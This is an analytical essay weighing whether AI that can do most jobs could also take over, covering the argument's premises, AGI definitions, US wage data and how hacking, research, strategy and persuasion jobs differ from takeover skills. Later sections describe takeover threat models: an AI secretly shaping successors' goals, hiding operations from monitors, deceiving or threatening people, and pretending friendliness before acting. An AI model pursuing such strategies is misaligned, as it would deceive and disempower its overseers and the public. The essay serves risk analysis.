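# The argument that AI able to do most jobs could also take over

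## The argument and its four premises

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over human institutions and resources and people cannot take that control back. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how likely a takeover is and about how capable an AI would have to be to carry one out. One argument holds that AI able to do most jobs could also take over, because people already use the necessary skills in their work.

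Companies and governments pay people to break into computer networks and report the weak points, do AI research, plan against rivals, and persuade others to buy or vote. According to the argument, an AI able to do most of the work in the economy could do this work too, and its owners could run a great many copies of it. A great many capable hackers, researchers, planners and persuaders working toward the same goal could gain and keep control of the world's institutions. So an AI that can do most jobs could take over if it tried.

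Set out step by step, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. *Coverage.* AI can do most economically valuable work at least as well as the people who do it for pay.
2. *Jobs.* AI research, hacking, strategic planning and persuasion are themselves paid work.
3. *Joint arrival.* An AI that reaches human level in most work reaches it in those four skills at about the same time.
4. *Sufficiency.* An AI with those skills at human level, run in the numbers available, could take over.

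*Conclusion.* An AI that can do most economically valuable work could take over if it tried.

Broad labor automation is a convenient name for the condition in the coverage premise. The condition is close to the definition of artificial general intelligence used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It concerns what an AI is able to do, so an AI could meet it while every office and factory still employed people. The conclusion is also conditional, so someone can accept the whole argument without believing that such AI exists or is near.

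A shorter version of the argument that stopped after the jobs premise would be invalid. It would infer that AI can hack because AI can do most work and hacking is work, but hacking could be among the work AI can't do. Similarly, a hospital employee who could do eighty of the hospital's hundred kinds of job may still be unable to perform surgery, because the surgeon's job may be among the other twenty.

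Suppose an AI could do 80 out of 100 kinds of job, and the 20 it couldn't do were random. The chance that it could do four particular jobs would be about 40 percent. If it could do 95, the chance would be about 81 percent. Real gaps aren't random, so the joint-arrival premise is a claim about which jobs the AI can't do. The jobs the hospital veteran can't do are mostly those that take years of special training, so she is far less likely to be able to operate than a random draw would suggest. An AI's gaps might be mostly in manual trades, which would make it far more likely to be able to do four kinds of desk work, or in work that requires long planning, which would make it less likely to be able to do a strategist's job.

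If joint arrival holds, it shows only that AI could match a competent hacker, researcher, planner or persuader. Many people already have these skills, and none of them has taken over the world. The argument therefore also needs the sufficiency premise, which says that these skills would be enough for AI to take over and relies heavily on the number of copies.

### Where the premises come from

In *Superintelligence* (2016, first published in 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to capabilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. He infers that a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence could become extremely powerful. One chapter describes the abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control, including hacking and strategizing. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide that summarizes the chapter,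 Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. That bar is much higher than the level of a good employee, so his argument is very different from the one about jobs.

Bostrom also allows that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, so he does not take joint arrival for granted. But he argues that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to produce the others. For instance, an AI that was strong in AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. This could happen even if joint arrival is false, since it requires only that one particular skill come early.

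*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to inferring power from intelligence. He pointed out that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity preceded the appearance of human beings and brought no comparable gain in power. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers power directly from intelligence. It is weaker against an argument that names particular skills, such as hacking and persuasion, because people have used these against institutions often enough for their effects to be familiar.

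The phrase "advanced capabilities" comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defines an AI as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research and persuasion. He chooses the tasks for the power they bring, whether or not they are jobs. Broad labor automation covers a wider range of tasks, including many, such as bookkeeping, that don't bring significant power. But it sets a lower standard, since AI only has to match the people who now do the work.

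Carlsmith does not claim that advanced capabilities are enough for a takeover. He writes that he deliberately set the bar low, so that some systems above it might not be very threatening even in aggregate, and that he has yet to hear of a threshold both necessary and sufficient for danger. In a footnote, he gives the more precise threshold he favors, which is machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. If this threshold replaces "most work," it follows almost automatically that the four skills arrive with it, because "roughly any task" already includes them. But the argument then concerns a more capable AI, which may arrive much later.

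Holden Karnofsky argued for sufficiency in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He recaps the abilities Bostrom describes, then sets them aside because he thinks the danger does not depend on capabilities vastly beyond those of humans. His AI is "merely human-level", meaning it can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. It wins once its copies outnumber people and gather more resources than people have. He compares the situation to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

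Bostrom, Carlsmith and Karnofsky do not argue for joint arrival. Bostrom allows for uneven skills, Carlsmith's definition specifies the dangerous abilities directly, and Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay starts with a system that already has the whole range of them. An AI that can do *anything* a remote worker can do is much more capable than one that can do *most* jobs, and the hospital example depends on that difference. Quoting any of the three in support of the full argument therefore leaves joint arrival unsupported.

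### Takeover, and the ability to bring one about

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three senses in which people could lose to AI. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

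Disenfranchisement can happen without a takeover. Bales imagines AI systems that leave most of Earth's resources to humanity and build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. People might live very well but have no say in most of what happened. That would be disenfranchisement but not a takeover as defined at the start, since humans would still control their institutions. Karnofsky uses "defeat" for a much harsher outcome, in which AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains everyone. Takeover, as used here, lies between the two. It means that people lose control of the institutions and resources they have now, but it doesn't specify what happens to their daily lives afterwards.

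Bales also explains why AI can gain power without people losing out. Unlike domination, which always has a victim, the power to get things done need not harm anyone. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer, for example, may grow rich while other people grow healthier. The ability to do most jobs is power of this harmless-looking kind, as is the ability to do AI research or hacking as well as professionals do. Only the sufficiency premise connects these abilities to control over people.

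Takeover capability is an AI's ability to take over if it tried, whatever its goals. This ability is separate from motive. Many armies could overthrow their own governments, but most never try. Karnofsky sets motive aside by asking readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. He then asks only whether the attempt would work. He thinks that if it would, people should worry even before they consider motives, because so few things in the world could end civilization if they "tried."

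Carlsmith considers AI capable of taking over much more likely than an actual takeover. He estimated a roughly 65 percent chance that, before 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by that date, in which such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, at about 5 percent, and he raised it to more than 10 percent the next year. Most of the gap comes from doubts about whether developers would build and deploy such systems with bad goals, and whether people would fail to correct the problem in time. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

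The ability to take over can still be harmful without a motive to use it. Bales defines power over people as the ability to control them, whether or not it is used. On that definition, AI systems able to take over would plausibly dominate people before they tried to do so. He regards this as fairly clear and focuses mostly on whether AI would use that power.

The word "AI" is also ambiguous, since either one general system or thousands of specialized ones might do most of the economy's work. Carlsmith observes that tasks such as translating languages or classifying proteins do not seem to require planning with a model of the world, and that an automated economy might rely mainly on systems that do no such planning. Such a collection of systems could satisfy the coverage premise even if no single member could take over. Bales allows that separate systems, each strong in its own field, might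 cooperate to seize power. Whether they would depends on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, what humans could offer them to stay out of it, and whether they can make firmer agreements with one another than with people. Even many copies of one general system would have to act together, and Karnofsky assumes that they do.

### What the argument is used for

The argument is most relevant to accounts of the future in which AI does nearly everything but never seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a future, in which people lose influence step by step without a coup, a sudden jump in AI ability or coordinated power-seeking by AI.

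Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Labor has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that income, so what workers buy influences what gets produced. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and their influence over production weakens. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose ground to firms that do not, and the winners can spend money on changing laws and public opinion so that AI replaces more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

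This story requires machine alternatives that outcompete people in almost all societal functions, including decision-making, which means broad labor automation or something beyond it. Incremental improvement can still produce AI that capable. If the four premises hold, the AI in the later part of the story could also stage a coup, so nobody can present gradual disempowerment as the danger that remains when AI is too weak to take over. The AI may well be weak at the beginning, but by the time people have lost their economic role, something other than weakness has to explain why it does not seize power. Perhaps it does not want to, or human safeguards prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this without giving up their thesis, because they argue that a coup is unnecessary, not that it is impossible.

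The main dispute over the gradual disempowerment paper is about motives and ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either involve misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want of it, or leave a small group of humans in power. It argues that wages may vanish, but capital income would still go to human owners. The few dozen people who lead the top states and AI companies would also have superintelligent assistants to warn them, if those assistants were truthful. A coauthor of the disempowerment paper replied in the comments that people can keep nominal control after losing real control. The British state, for example, still collects revenue in the name of a king who has very little say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

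Another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* thought the example supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and the commenter argued that later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. This seems the better reading of the history, and it suggests that the ability to take over could matter even without a coup, since AI systems able to win a fight might obtain concessions without starting one. The transfer of influence would look slow and peaceful, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the threat of force would help drive it.

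The argument is that AI able to do most jobs could also take over. The converse, that AI could take over only if it could do most jobs, does not follow and may well be false. Carlsmith says that his favored threshold, machines better and cheaper at roughly any task, is not necessary for the threats he discusses. An AI that was superb at hacking and persuasion and hopeless at nursing, plumbing and primary-school teaching could not do most of the economy's work but might still be dangerous. So the fact that AI cannot yet do most jobs is not enough evidence that it could not take over.

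## Decide what "most work" means

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The coverage premise is slightly weaker, because an AI can satisfy it by matching people, without any particular degree of autonomy. Both depend on the word "most". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, points out that OpenAI's wording leaves unclear which tasks qualify and how many of them count as "most".

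Two people can therefore apply the definition to the same model and disagree. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it did not, because it still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. Her example doesn't settle the dispute, because an AI could fail at that and hundreds of other things and still do most of the economy's work, so Ball and Cotra would first have to agree on what to count.

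OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Such an AI would presumably be better than people at planning and research, so this definition comes close to assuming that the ability to do most jobs and the ability to take over arrive together. But it provides no way to check whether an AI qualifies, whereas people can measure work once they have chosen a unit.

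### Tasks, workers or wages

Employers often automate some of the tasks in a job long before they automate the whole job, which is a good reason to count tasks. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected at least 80 percent, compared with 5 percent of US workers. If those staff are right, and the same is true of everyone else's work, AI could do most of the tasks in the economy and still be unable to do any job from beginning to end.

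An AI that can do most work might be able to do only four-fifths of a professional hacker's tasks. The argument that it could also take over would then depend on which tasks it couldn't do. An AI that couldn't write reports for clients could still break into their networks, but one that couldn't find a way in might not be a threat, however good its reports were.

Counting tasks also requires a list of tasks, and the lists differ greatly. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, has 232 work activities, while the European Commission's ESCO has about 14,000 skills. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), who mention both lists in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, warn that a full list may be too long to use and that any shorter selection may be hard to justify. The same AI could pass 50 percent on one list and fall short on another.

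Workers are easier to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in the US in May 2025, the largest occupation, and 37,200 computer and information research scientists, the occupation closest to AI research. The aides get more than a hundred times the weight of the scientists if occupations are weighted by number of workers, but roughly thirty times if they are weighted by total wages, because the scientists earn far more. Wages fit the phrase "economically valuable" better, since they show roughly what employers will pay for the work. Neither method measures how useful a skill would be in a takeover.

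Wages also change. Morris and colleagues note that the economic value of a task varies with time and place, and that AI itself will probably alter it. If AI did most of today's work cheaply, people would move to the work it could not do, which could grow to make up most of the economy. Something like this happened with farming. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, so farm machinery comes close to doing most of the work of that time, but nobody expects it to take over. A usable definition needs a fixed list of jobs, and today's jobs are the obvious choice.

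### How much an AI could do without the four skills

Multiplying employment by average pay gives a US wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. Computer and information research scientists earn about $5.7 billion of it. Information security analysts, the closest occupation to hacking in the Bureau's list, number 190,650 and earn about $25 billion. The list has no occupation for strategists, but the closest are management analysts, who advise organizations on how to operate (898,280 people, about $102 billion), and chief executives (204,350 people, about $55 billion).

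The table shows what an AI could leave undone, starting with the narrowest choice of occupations and ending with a very broad one.

| Occupations the AI can't do | Share of US jobs | Share of US wages |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists; information security analysts | 0.15% | 0.29% |
| The same, plus management analysts and chief executives | 0.86% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus software developers and general and operations managers | 4.2% | 8.4% |
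| Every occupation in management, business, finance, computing, mathematics and law | 18% | 32% |

An AI that could do none of the work of the scientists, security analysts, management analysts and chief executives could still do 98 percent of the economy's work, measured by wages. If it also couldn't do the work of software developers and general managers, who have some of the same skills, it could still do almost 92 percent. The last row deliberately excludes too much. It removes every manager, accountant, programmer and lawyer in the country, including many people who persuade others for a living. The AI could still do most work by either measure, with 82 percent of jobs and 68 percent of wages.

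By the same figures, an AI would have to cover more than 98.3 percent of wages before arithmetic alone guaranteed that it could do *any* of the work of the four occupations in the second row. For computer research alone, the figure is about 99.95 percent. So the arithmetic allows an AI to do "most", "the great majority" or even "95 percent" of work without having any of the skills a takeover needs.

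The Bureau's figures leave out the self-employed, household workers and most of farming, and they convert hourly pay to annual pay as if everyone worked full time. They also leave out military occupations. Planning against rivals is a large part of what senior officers do, but the armed forces are much too small, next to 155 million civilian jobs, for including them to change the result.

An AI that could nurse, teach, lay bricks and keep accounts but could not write or attack software would be very strange, given that people already use language models to write software. Whether an AI that could do most jobs would also have the four skills depends on how closely skills go together in AI systems.

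### All work, or only work at a computer

Karnofsky's hypothetical AI can do anything a remote worker can do. Restricting "work" in this way makes sense because someone at a desk can write malware, run experiments on AI models, plan a campaign and persuade people. An AI that excelled at all of this would be worth worrying about even if robots still could not do manual work such as changing bedsheets.

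Counting all work can exclude an AI with the skills that would be useful for a takeover. Management, business and finance, computing and mathematics, architecture and engineering, and law are a crude stand-in for desk work, and together they account for about 34 percent of US wages. An AI that could do every job in these fields, and nothing else, would be a superb researcher, hacker and strategist, but it would still be well short of able to do most economically valuable work.

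If only these fields count, an AI can lack fewer skills and still do most of the work. Scientists, security analysts, management analysts and chief executives earn about 5 percent of wages in these fields, compared with 1.7 percent of all wages. Adding software developers and general managers raises the share to about 25 percent, compared with 8 percent of all wages. The 5 and 25 percent figures are somewhat too high, because the stand-in omits office clerks and others who spend the day at a screen. But an AI that could do none of the work in that 25 percent would lack a large part of its supposed specialty, which makes it more plausible that the abilities would arrive together. This is still an assumption, because the other three-quarters is most of the work, and an AI might be able to do it without those abilities.

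Restricting the definition to cognitive work makes the sufficiency premise harder to defend, because an AI that can do only desk work depends on people for physical work, including the upkeep of its own power supply. The phrase "cognitive work" is also vague. A nurse's work, for example, is partly diagnosis and record-keeping and partly lifting patients. Wikipedia's definition of AGI requires human-level ability across "virtually all cognitive tasks", and Cotra complains in Planned Obsolescence that people easily read phrases like this in massively different ways.

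### Typical worker or top expert

OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. One definition that Sarma and colleagues collect requires AI to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Another requires it to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

"Typical human" is a poor standard for specialized work. The typical adult can't break into a bank's network, so an AI that always failed at this would match the typical adult. Morris and colleagues observe that data on average adults is easier to get, but that comparing AI with experts can be more useful for skills that affect safety or the economy, such as comparing it with expert coders when the worry is cybersecurity. The coverage premise avoids the problem by comparing AI with the people who do each job for pay.

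Even among those people, it matters a lot whether the AI is compared with the median or the best. An AI as good as the median security analyst is worse than half of the analysts it might have to get past, so it would need large numbers, speed or some other advantage to win. An AI as good as the best analyst alive starts from a much stronger position, which makes the sufficiency premise easier to believe. But coverage is then much harder to achieve, because the AI must also equal the best surgeon, the best trial lawyer and the best kindergarten teacher. The median is the better choice for an argument about AI that can do people's jobs, because employers hire median workers all the time. Someone who chooses it can't then argue for sufficiency by assuming that the AI matches the world's best hackers.

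### From "most" to "all"

The argument doesn't need the joint-arrival premise if "most" is replaced with "all", which goes slightly further than Carlsmith's "roughly any task". If AI can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as the people paid to do it, and hacking is such work, then AI can hack at least as well as professional hackers. The same reasoning applies to AI research, strategic planning and persuasion.

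But the revised argument may start to apply only much later. If AI could do 60 percent of the economy's work fifteen years before it could do all of it, the revised argument would not apply during those fifteen years, when AI might already have the four skills but still be unable to install a bathroom. Defenders of the original argument want to draw a conclusion about that period, and for that they need joint arrival.

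Well-known forecasts of human-level AI use "every" or "all", and their results depend heavily on small differences in wording. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 researchers answered questions nearly identical to those in earlier rounds. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about when all occupations will become fully automatable.

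*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. For every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later. Yet the second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

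Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as depending on deployment as well as ability, which would explain some delay. But the researchers were estimating when occupations would become automat*able*, which is a question about ability. Perhaps people think of a "task" as something short and well defined, but picture a surgeon or a priest when they read "occupation".

The gap persisted in the next round of the survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 using answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098, still 56 years apart. The survey team is unsure why the gap is so large, and thinks that differences in definitions and phrasing may explain part of it. Neither date is a good guide to current opinion,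 because only about 10 percent of the researchers contacted replied, people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, and the answers are almost two years old. But one person could cite 2042 and another 2098 from the same survey as the date when AI will be able to do all human work, and neither date is a forecast for *most* work.

AI Impacts also tells respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror. By the same reasoning, an AI could count as able to do "every task" even if no country would let it sit in a parliament or command an army. People exercise much of their power over one another through such offices, so an AI with all four skills might still have to work through human officeholders to take over.

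### One system or many services

OpenAI's definition refers to "systems" in the plural, so a large collection of specialized programs might satisfy it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, rather than the single agent with its own goals that people tend to imagine. A service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and then delivers the result.

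Drexler included AI research among the services. One service might propose designs for new systems, another might train them and a third might test them, automating AI research piece by piece. Whenever the economy needed a new skill, these services could produce a new service to supply it. Together, the services could eventually do any job, and Drexler thought the collection would deserve to be called general intelligence. He argued that automating the economy does not require a general agent, not that building one is impossible.

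In Drexler's economy, the coverage and jobs premises are true, but joint arrival is true only of the collection of services, not of any single one. The hacking service can break into a network but has no plan for what to do there, and the planning service can't carry out the strategies it draws up. A takeover would require combining the services. A person might do that, or the services might cooperate on their own, which Bales considers possible but far from certain.

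Since 2019 the leading AI companies have mostly trained large general models and offered the same model to programmers, lawyers, researchers and office workers. For example, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, wrote most of the text of a RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, under human direction and with human checking. People use the same models to write software. This is good evidence against the idea that automation will naturally divide the four skills among separate systems. A copy used for bookkeeping may also be able to hack, in which case it wouldn't need a separate hacking service.

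But a model that people use in many occupations may not be good at all of them. Morris and colleagues calculated that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored about two standard deviations above the average for human experts on a mathematics contest, which would put it in the top 3 percent. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored about one standard deviation below the human average, in the bottom 16 percent. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both. General models can evidently lose a weakness quickly. But these results cover only two tests and two models, and newer models have since replaced both. They can't show that hacking, research, planning and persuasion will all reach a professional standard together.

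Drexler's picture also still fits how people use these models. A company typically gives each copy a specific task and the tools and permissions it needs, and the copy stops when the work is done. That is close to a service, even though the model is general. Such limits can keep a copy that does bookkeeping from reaching anything worth hacking, but the copy still has the ability to hack. The limits therefore affect whether an attempt would succeed more than whether one system could have all the skills.

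The present arrangement could also change. Small specialized models may be cheaper for routine work, and robots may run on different models from office software. But as long as companies keep using general models for desk work, the most useful version of the coverage premise is that a single model can do most jobs, weighted by wages, as well as the typical person paid to do each one. That version is close to OpenAI's wording and doesn't assume that the model has the four skills.

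## Check which takeover skills are paid jobs

Employers pay people to do AI research, break into networks, plan strategy and persuade others, so the premise that takeover skills are paid jobs is true as stated. But a paid job can be much easier than the takeover skill it resembles. A burglar, for example, needs more than a locksmith's ability to open doors, because he also has to work quietly and leave before the police arrive. The premise supports the argument only if the paid version of each skill is close to the version a takeover would require.

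### What a takeover would require

Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that might be especially important to an AI seeking control. As *Superintelligence 8* summarizes them, intelligence amplification would let the AI make itself smarter, and strategizing would let it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. It could use social manipulation to win support and escape human control, and hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research could give it weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would earn it money to spend on the takeover.

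Carlsmith's short list consists of scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. He later discusses eleven factors that could affect whether an AI's bid for power succeeds. Several, such as computing power, money, automated factories and human labor, are resources more than skills. He also includes secrecy, coordination among copies and the capacity for destruction, which Bostrom doesn't list separately.

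Bostrom's and Carlsmith's lists both contain hacking, strategy, persuasion and technical research. Carlsmith drew partly on Bostrom, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent lists would be. A better reason to take these skills seriously is that people who seized power in the past relied on planning, supporters, money and weapons, and computers now control much of the money and some of the weapons.

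It also makes sense to examine the skills one at a time. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* that the worry doesn't depend on a single, unified general intelligence. An AI is dangerous if it is very good at various tasks that help it gain power, and they suggest calling this "supercapability".

The table pairs Bostrom's six skills and two of Carlsmith's additions with the nearest civilian occupations in O*NET. The matches for strategy and persuasion are loose because many occupations involve some of each.

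| Skill | Nearest occupation | What the job consists of | What a takeover would require beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research (intelligence amplification) | Computer and information research scientists | Analyzing problems, designing software, judging project plans | Computing power and data that the owners don't know the AI is using for its own ends |
| Hacking | Penetration testers | Finding weaknesses with the owner's permission and reporting them | Getting in and staying in while defenders try to stop it |
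| Strategic planning | Management analysts; chief executives | Advising an organization or setting its goals | A plan that works against governments, with no earlier success to copy |
| Persuasion (social manipulation) | Sales representatives; fundraisers; public relations specialists | Winning customers, donors and good publicity | Winning over particular people who have strong reasons to refuse |
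| Technology research | Engineers; natural scientists | Designing products and running experiments | Laboratories, factories and workers that opponents can't take away |
| Making money (economic productivity) | Financial analysts; managers; most other jobs | Producing things that people will pay for | Keeping the money when authorities try to freeze it |
| Secrecy | No close match | | Hiding large operations for a long time |
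| Coordination among copies | No close match; managers coordinate people openly | | Acting together without alerting anyone |

An AI that can do most economically valuable work can presumably earn money by doing it, so the ability to make money follows almost directly from the coverage premise. The other skills need a closer look.

### AI research

The closest occupation, which O*NET OnLine lists as *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, covers far more than AI. Its fifteen tasks include designing software, maintaining networks, judging whether a project is feasible, setting goals and approving budgets. Of the workers surveyed, 48 percent reported a lot of freedom to determine their own tasks, priorities and goals, and the rest reported less.

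An AI could write the code, run the experiments and report the results without being able to choose a good question. Such an AI would be very useful to a human research team, but on its own it might spend months improving something unimportant. Good engineering may be enough if progress in AI comes mostly from trying many ideas quickly, but if it depends on a few unusual insights, the AI might do nine-tenths of the work and still need people to supply those insights.

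An AI that can do the whole job as well as a typical scientist can also choose questions as well as one. This answers the objection for some versions of the coverage premise, although typical scientists rarely make the choices that lead to breakthroughs.

The researcher's employer also supplies the computing power. Carlsmith notes that an AI trying to improve itself might need computing power, data and a lot of trial and error, some of which would require waiting for real-world results. If training the AI was very expensive, training a better one could cost even more. An AI that had escaped from its developer would have to get these resources itself without people noticing.

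But an AI might not have to escape. An AI company will pay for research that makes AI more capable, so the AI could improve its successors by doing its job. It would need to hide only its efforts to give them its own goals. AI research is therefore the takeover skill that most closely matches paid work.

The AI would still need to know how to give its successors those goals. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by Salib that an AI may be unable to control its improved successors' goals, and may therefore see self-improvement as a risk. Human researchers have a similar problem giving AI the goals they intend. An AI that matched a typical researcher would not have solved it either, though copying its own goals might be easier than copying human goals.

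### Hacking

Penetration testers attack computer systems at the owner's request. O*NET OnLine's *Penetration Testers* lists 22 tasks and rates the importance of each out of 100. Documenting findings is rated highest, at 96. Trying to gain access to networks, applications or computers is rated 84, below writing audit reports (90) and keeping up with hacking trends (88). Breaking in is a small part of the job: by a rough count, five of the 22 tasks involve preparing or carrying out an attack, and the others are mostly reporting, auditing, reading and repair.

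That part is easier than a real attack because the client and tester agree on what to attack and for how long, and the tester won't be prosecuted for setting off an alarm. An intruder with no such agreement has to get in and then stay in while people search for it, perhaps on many systems for months. Each time defenders find the intruder, they can repair the weakness it used and warn everyone else. Carlsmith argues that an AI could be an excellent hacker by some absolute standard and still fail, because it would face the defenses of its own time, which other AI systems may have helped to build.

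Some of the differences make the intruder's job easier. A tester has to examine everything the client asked about and write it up, whereas an intruder can just look for the weakest target. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky says he suspects that a lot of software has weaknesses and that finding them doesn't take exceptional skill. If he is right, an AI with ordinary professional skill could probably steal money or computing power from somebody. Keeping control of a particular military network or power grid would be much harder, because the AI couldn't switch to an easier target and the owners would fight to get it back.

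### Strategic planning

Many jobs involve planning. O*NET lists a general work activity called "Developing Objectives and Strategies", which means setting long-range objectives and specifying the actions to achieve them. It rates the activity's importance at 65 out of 100 even for penetration testers, and also lists it for computer research scientists. An AI that could do most desk jobs would need to be able to do at least some planning.

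People who plan for a living can usually learn from precedents. A consultant advising an airline on a new route can study similar routes that other airlines opened, and the airline can close the route if it loses money. A defense official can study past wars, and colleagues criticize her plan before anyone acts on it. An AI planning a takeover could study past coups and revolutions, but nobody has ever taken control of all the major powers at once. It would have to predict how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond to something they had never seen.

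Carlsmith distinguishes strategic awareness from skill at strategy. An AI is strategically aware if it can work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or if someone tried to turn it off. Ordinary business planning requires similar reasoning, so an AI that can do most desk jobs would probably have this awareness. But seeing that an army's support would be useful is much easier than finding a way to get it.

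*Superintelligence 8* describes a takeover scenario from Bostrom that has four stages. The AI first helps researchers improve it, then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly. The planning would be hardest in the secret stage, when the AI has to decide how long to wait. If it acts early, it may be too weak to win, but if it waits, people may discover the plan or build a rival. Chief executives sometimes face a similar choice when they launch a product. A general deciding when to attack is a closer comparison, though a general usually has an army left if the first attack fails.

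### Persuasion

O*NET defines "Selling or Influencing Others" as convincing people to buy goods or otherwise to change their minds or actions. A takeover would broadly require this too, but the definition leaves out who has to be convinced. A salesperson who convinces five customers out of a hundred may be doing very well, and a canvasser who wins a few votes on each street can help swing an election. Neither depends on convincing any one person, but an AI that needed a particular general to stand aside couldn't make up for his refusal by convincing other people.

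The general would also be harder to convince. Buying a vacuum cleaner is legal and costs little, whereas helping an AI seize power could end his career or send him to prison. His colleagues might notice a change in his behavior, and many institutions require several people to approve a large payment or the use of a weapon. Lobbyists persuade powerful people for a living, but they mostly ask for things officials can legally grant and publicly defend.

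A takeover might not depend on such people, at least at first. Karnofsky imagines human allies renting property and servers on behalf of AI systems. Carlsmith adds that an AI could pay people, make them promises, deceive them or threaten them. An AI could approach many people for this kind of help and work with the few who agreed, much as a salesperson does. Success in sales is therefore good evidence that an AI could recruit helpers, but weak evidence that it could persuade the head of an army to switch sides.

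### Skills with no lawful job

An employer gives an employee a computer, a password, a building to work in and colleagues who assume she is supposed to be there. An AI working toward a takeover would lose most of this as soon as people understood what it was doing.

Acting without permission doesn't really take extra skill. A bookkeeper who can transfer the firm's money when her manager asks can usually transfer it when he doesn't. Hiding the theft takes a separate skill that honest bookkeepers get little practice at.

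An AI attempting a takeover would have a lot to hide. Carlsmith expects governments, companies, financial institutions and the owners of computing centers to monitor the places where an AI could gain power. Manufacturing and some kinds of research also require buildings and equipment that are hard to conceal. An AI with excellent engineering skills might still fail because someone noticed that a warehouse was using too much electricity.

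Carlsmith thinks an AI might eventually operate openly, with some people supporting or tolerating it, and that it could gain much of its power peacefully by selling useful goods and services. The ability to do ordinary jobs would then directly help it take over, and people might recognize the danger only when the AI refused to give up what it had earned.

An AI may have a takeover skill even if no human job requires it. No employer hires people to coordinate millions of identical minds, but Carlsmith suggests that copies of one AI may share information and work together much more effectively than human groups can. Their similarity alone might give them this ability.

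### Work with help and work against resistance

Most people do their jobs with others' help. Of the penetration testers in O*NET's survey, 84 percent called working in a team very or extremely important. Among computer research scientists, 51 percent called it extremely important, and 62 percent reported constant contact with others. Colleagues answer questions and catch mistakes. Copies of an AI could do some of this for each other, but they may all miss the same mistake.

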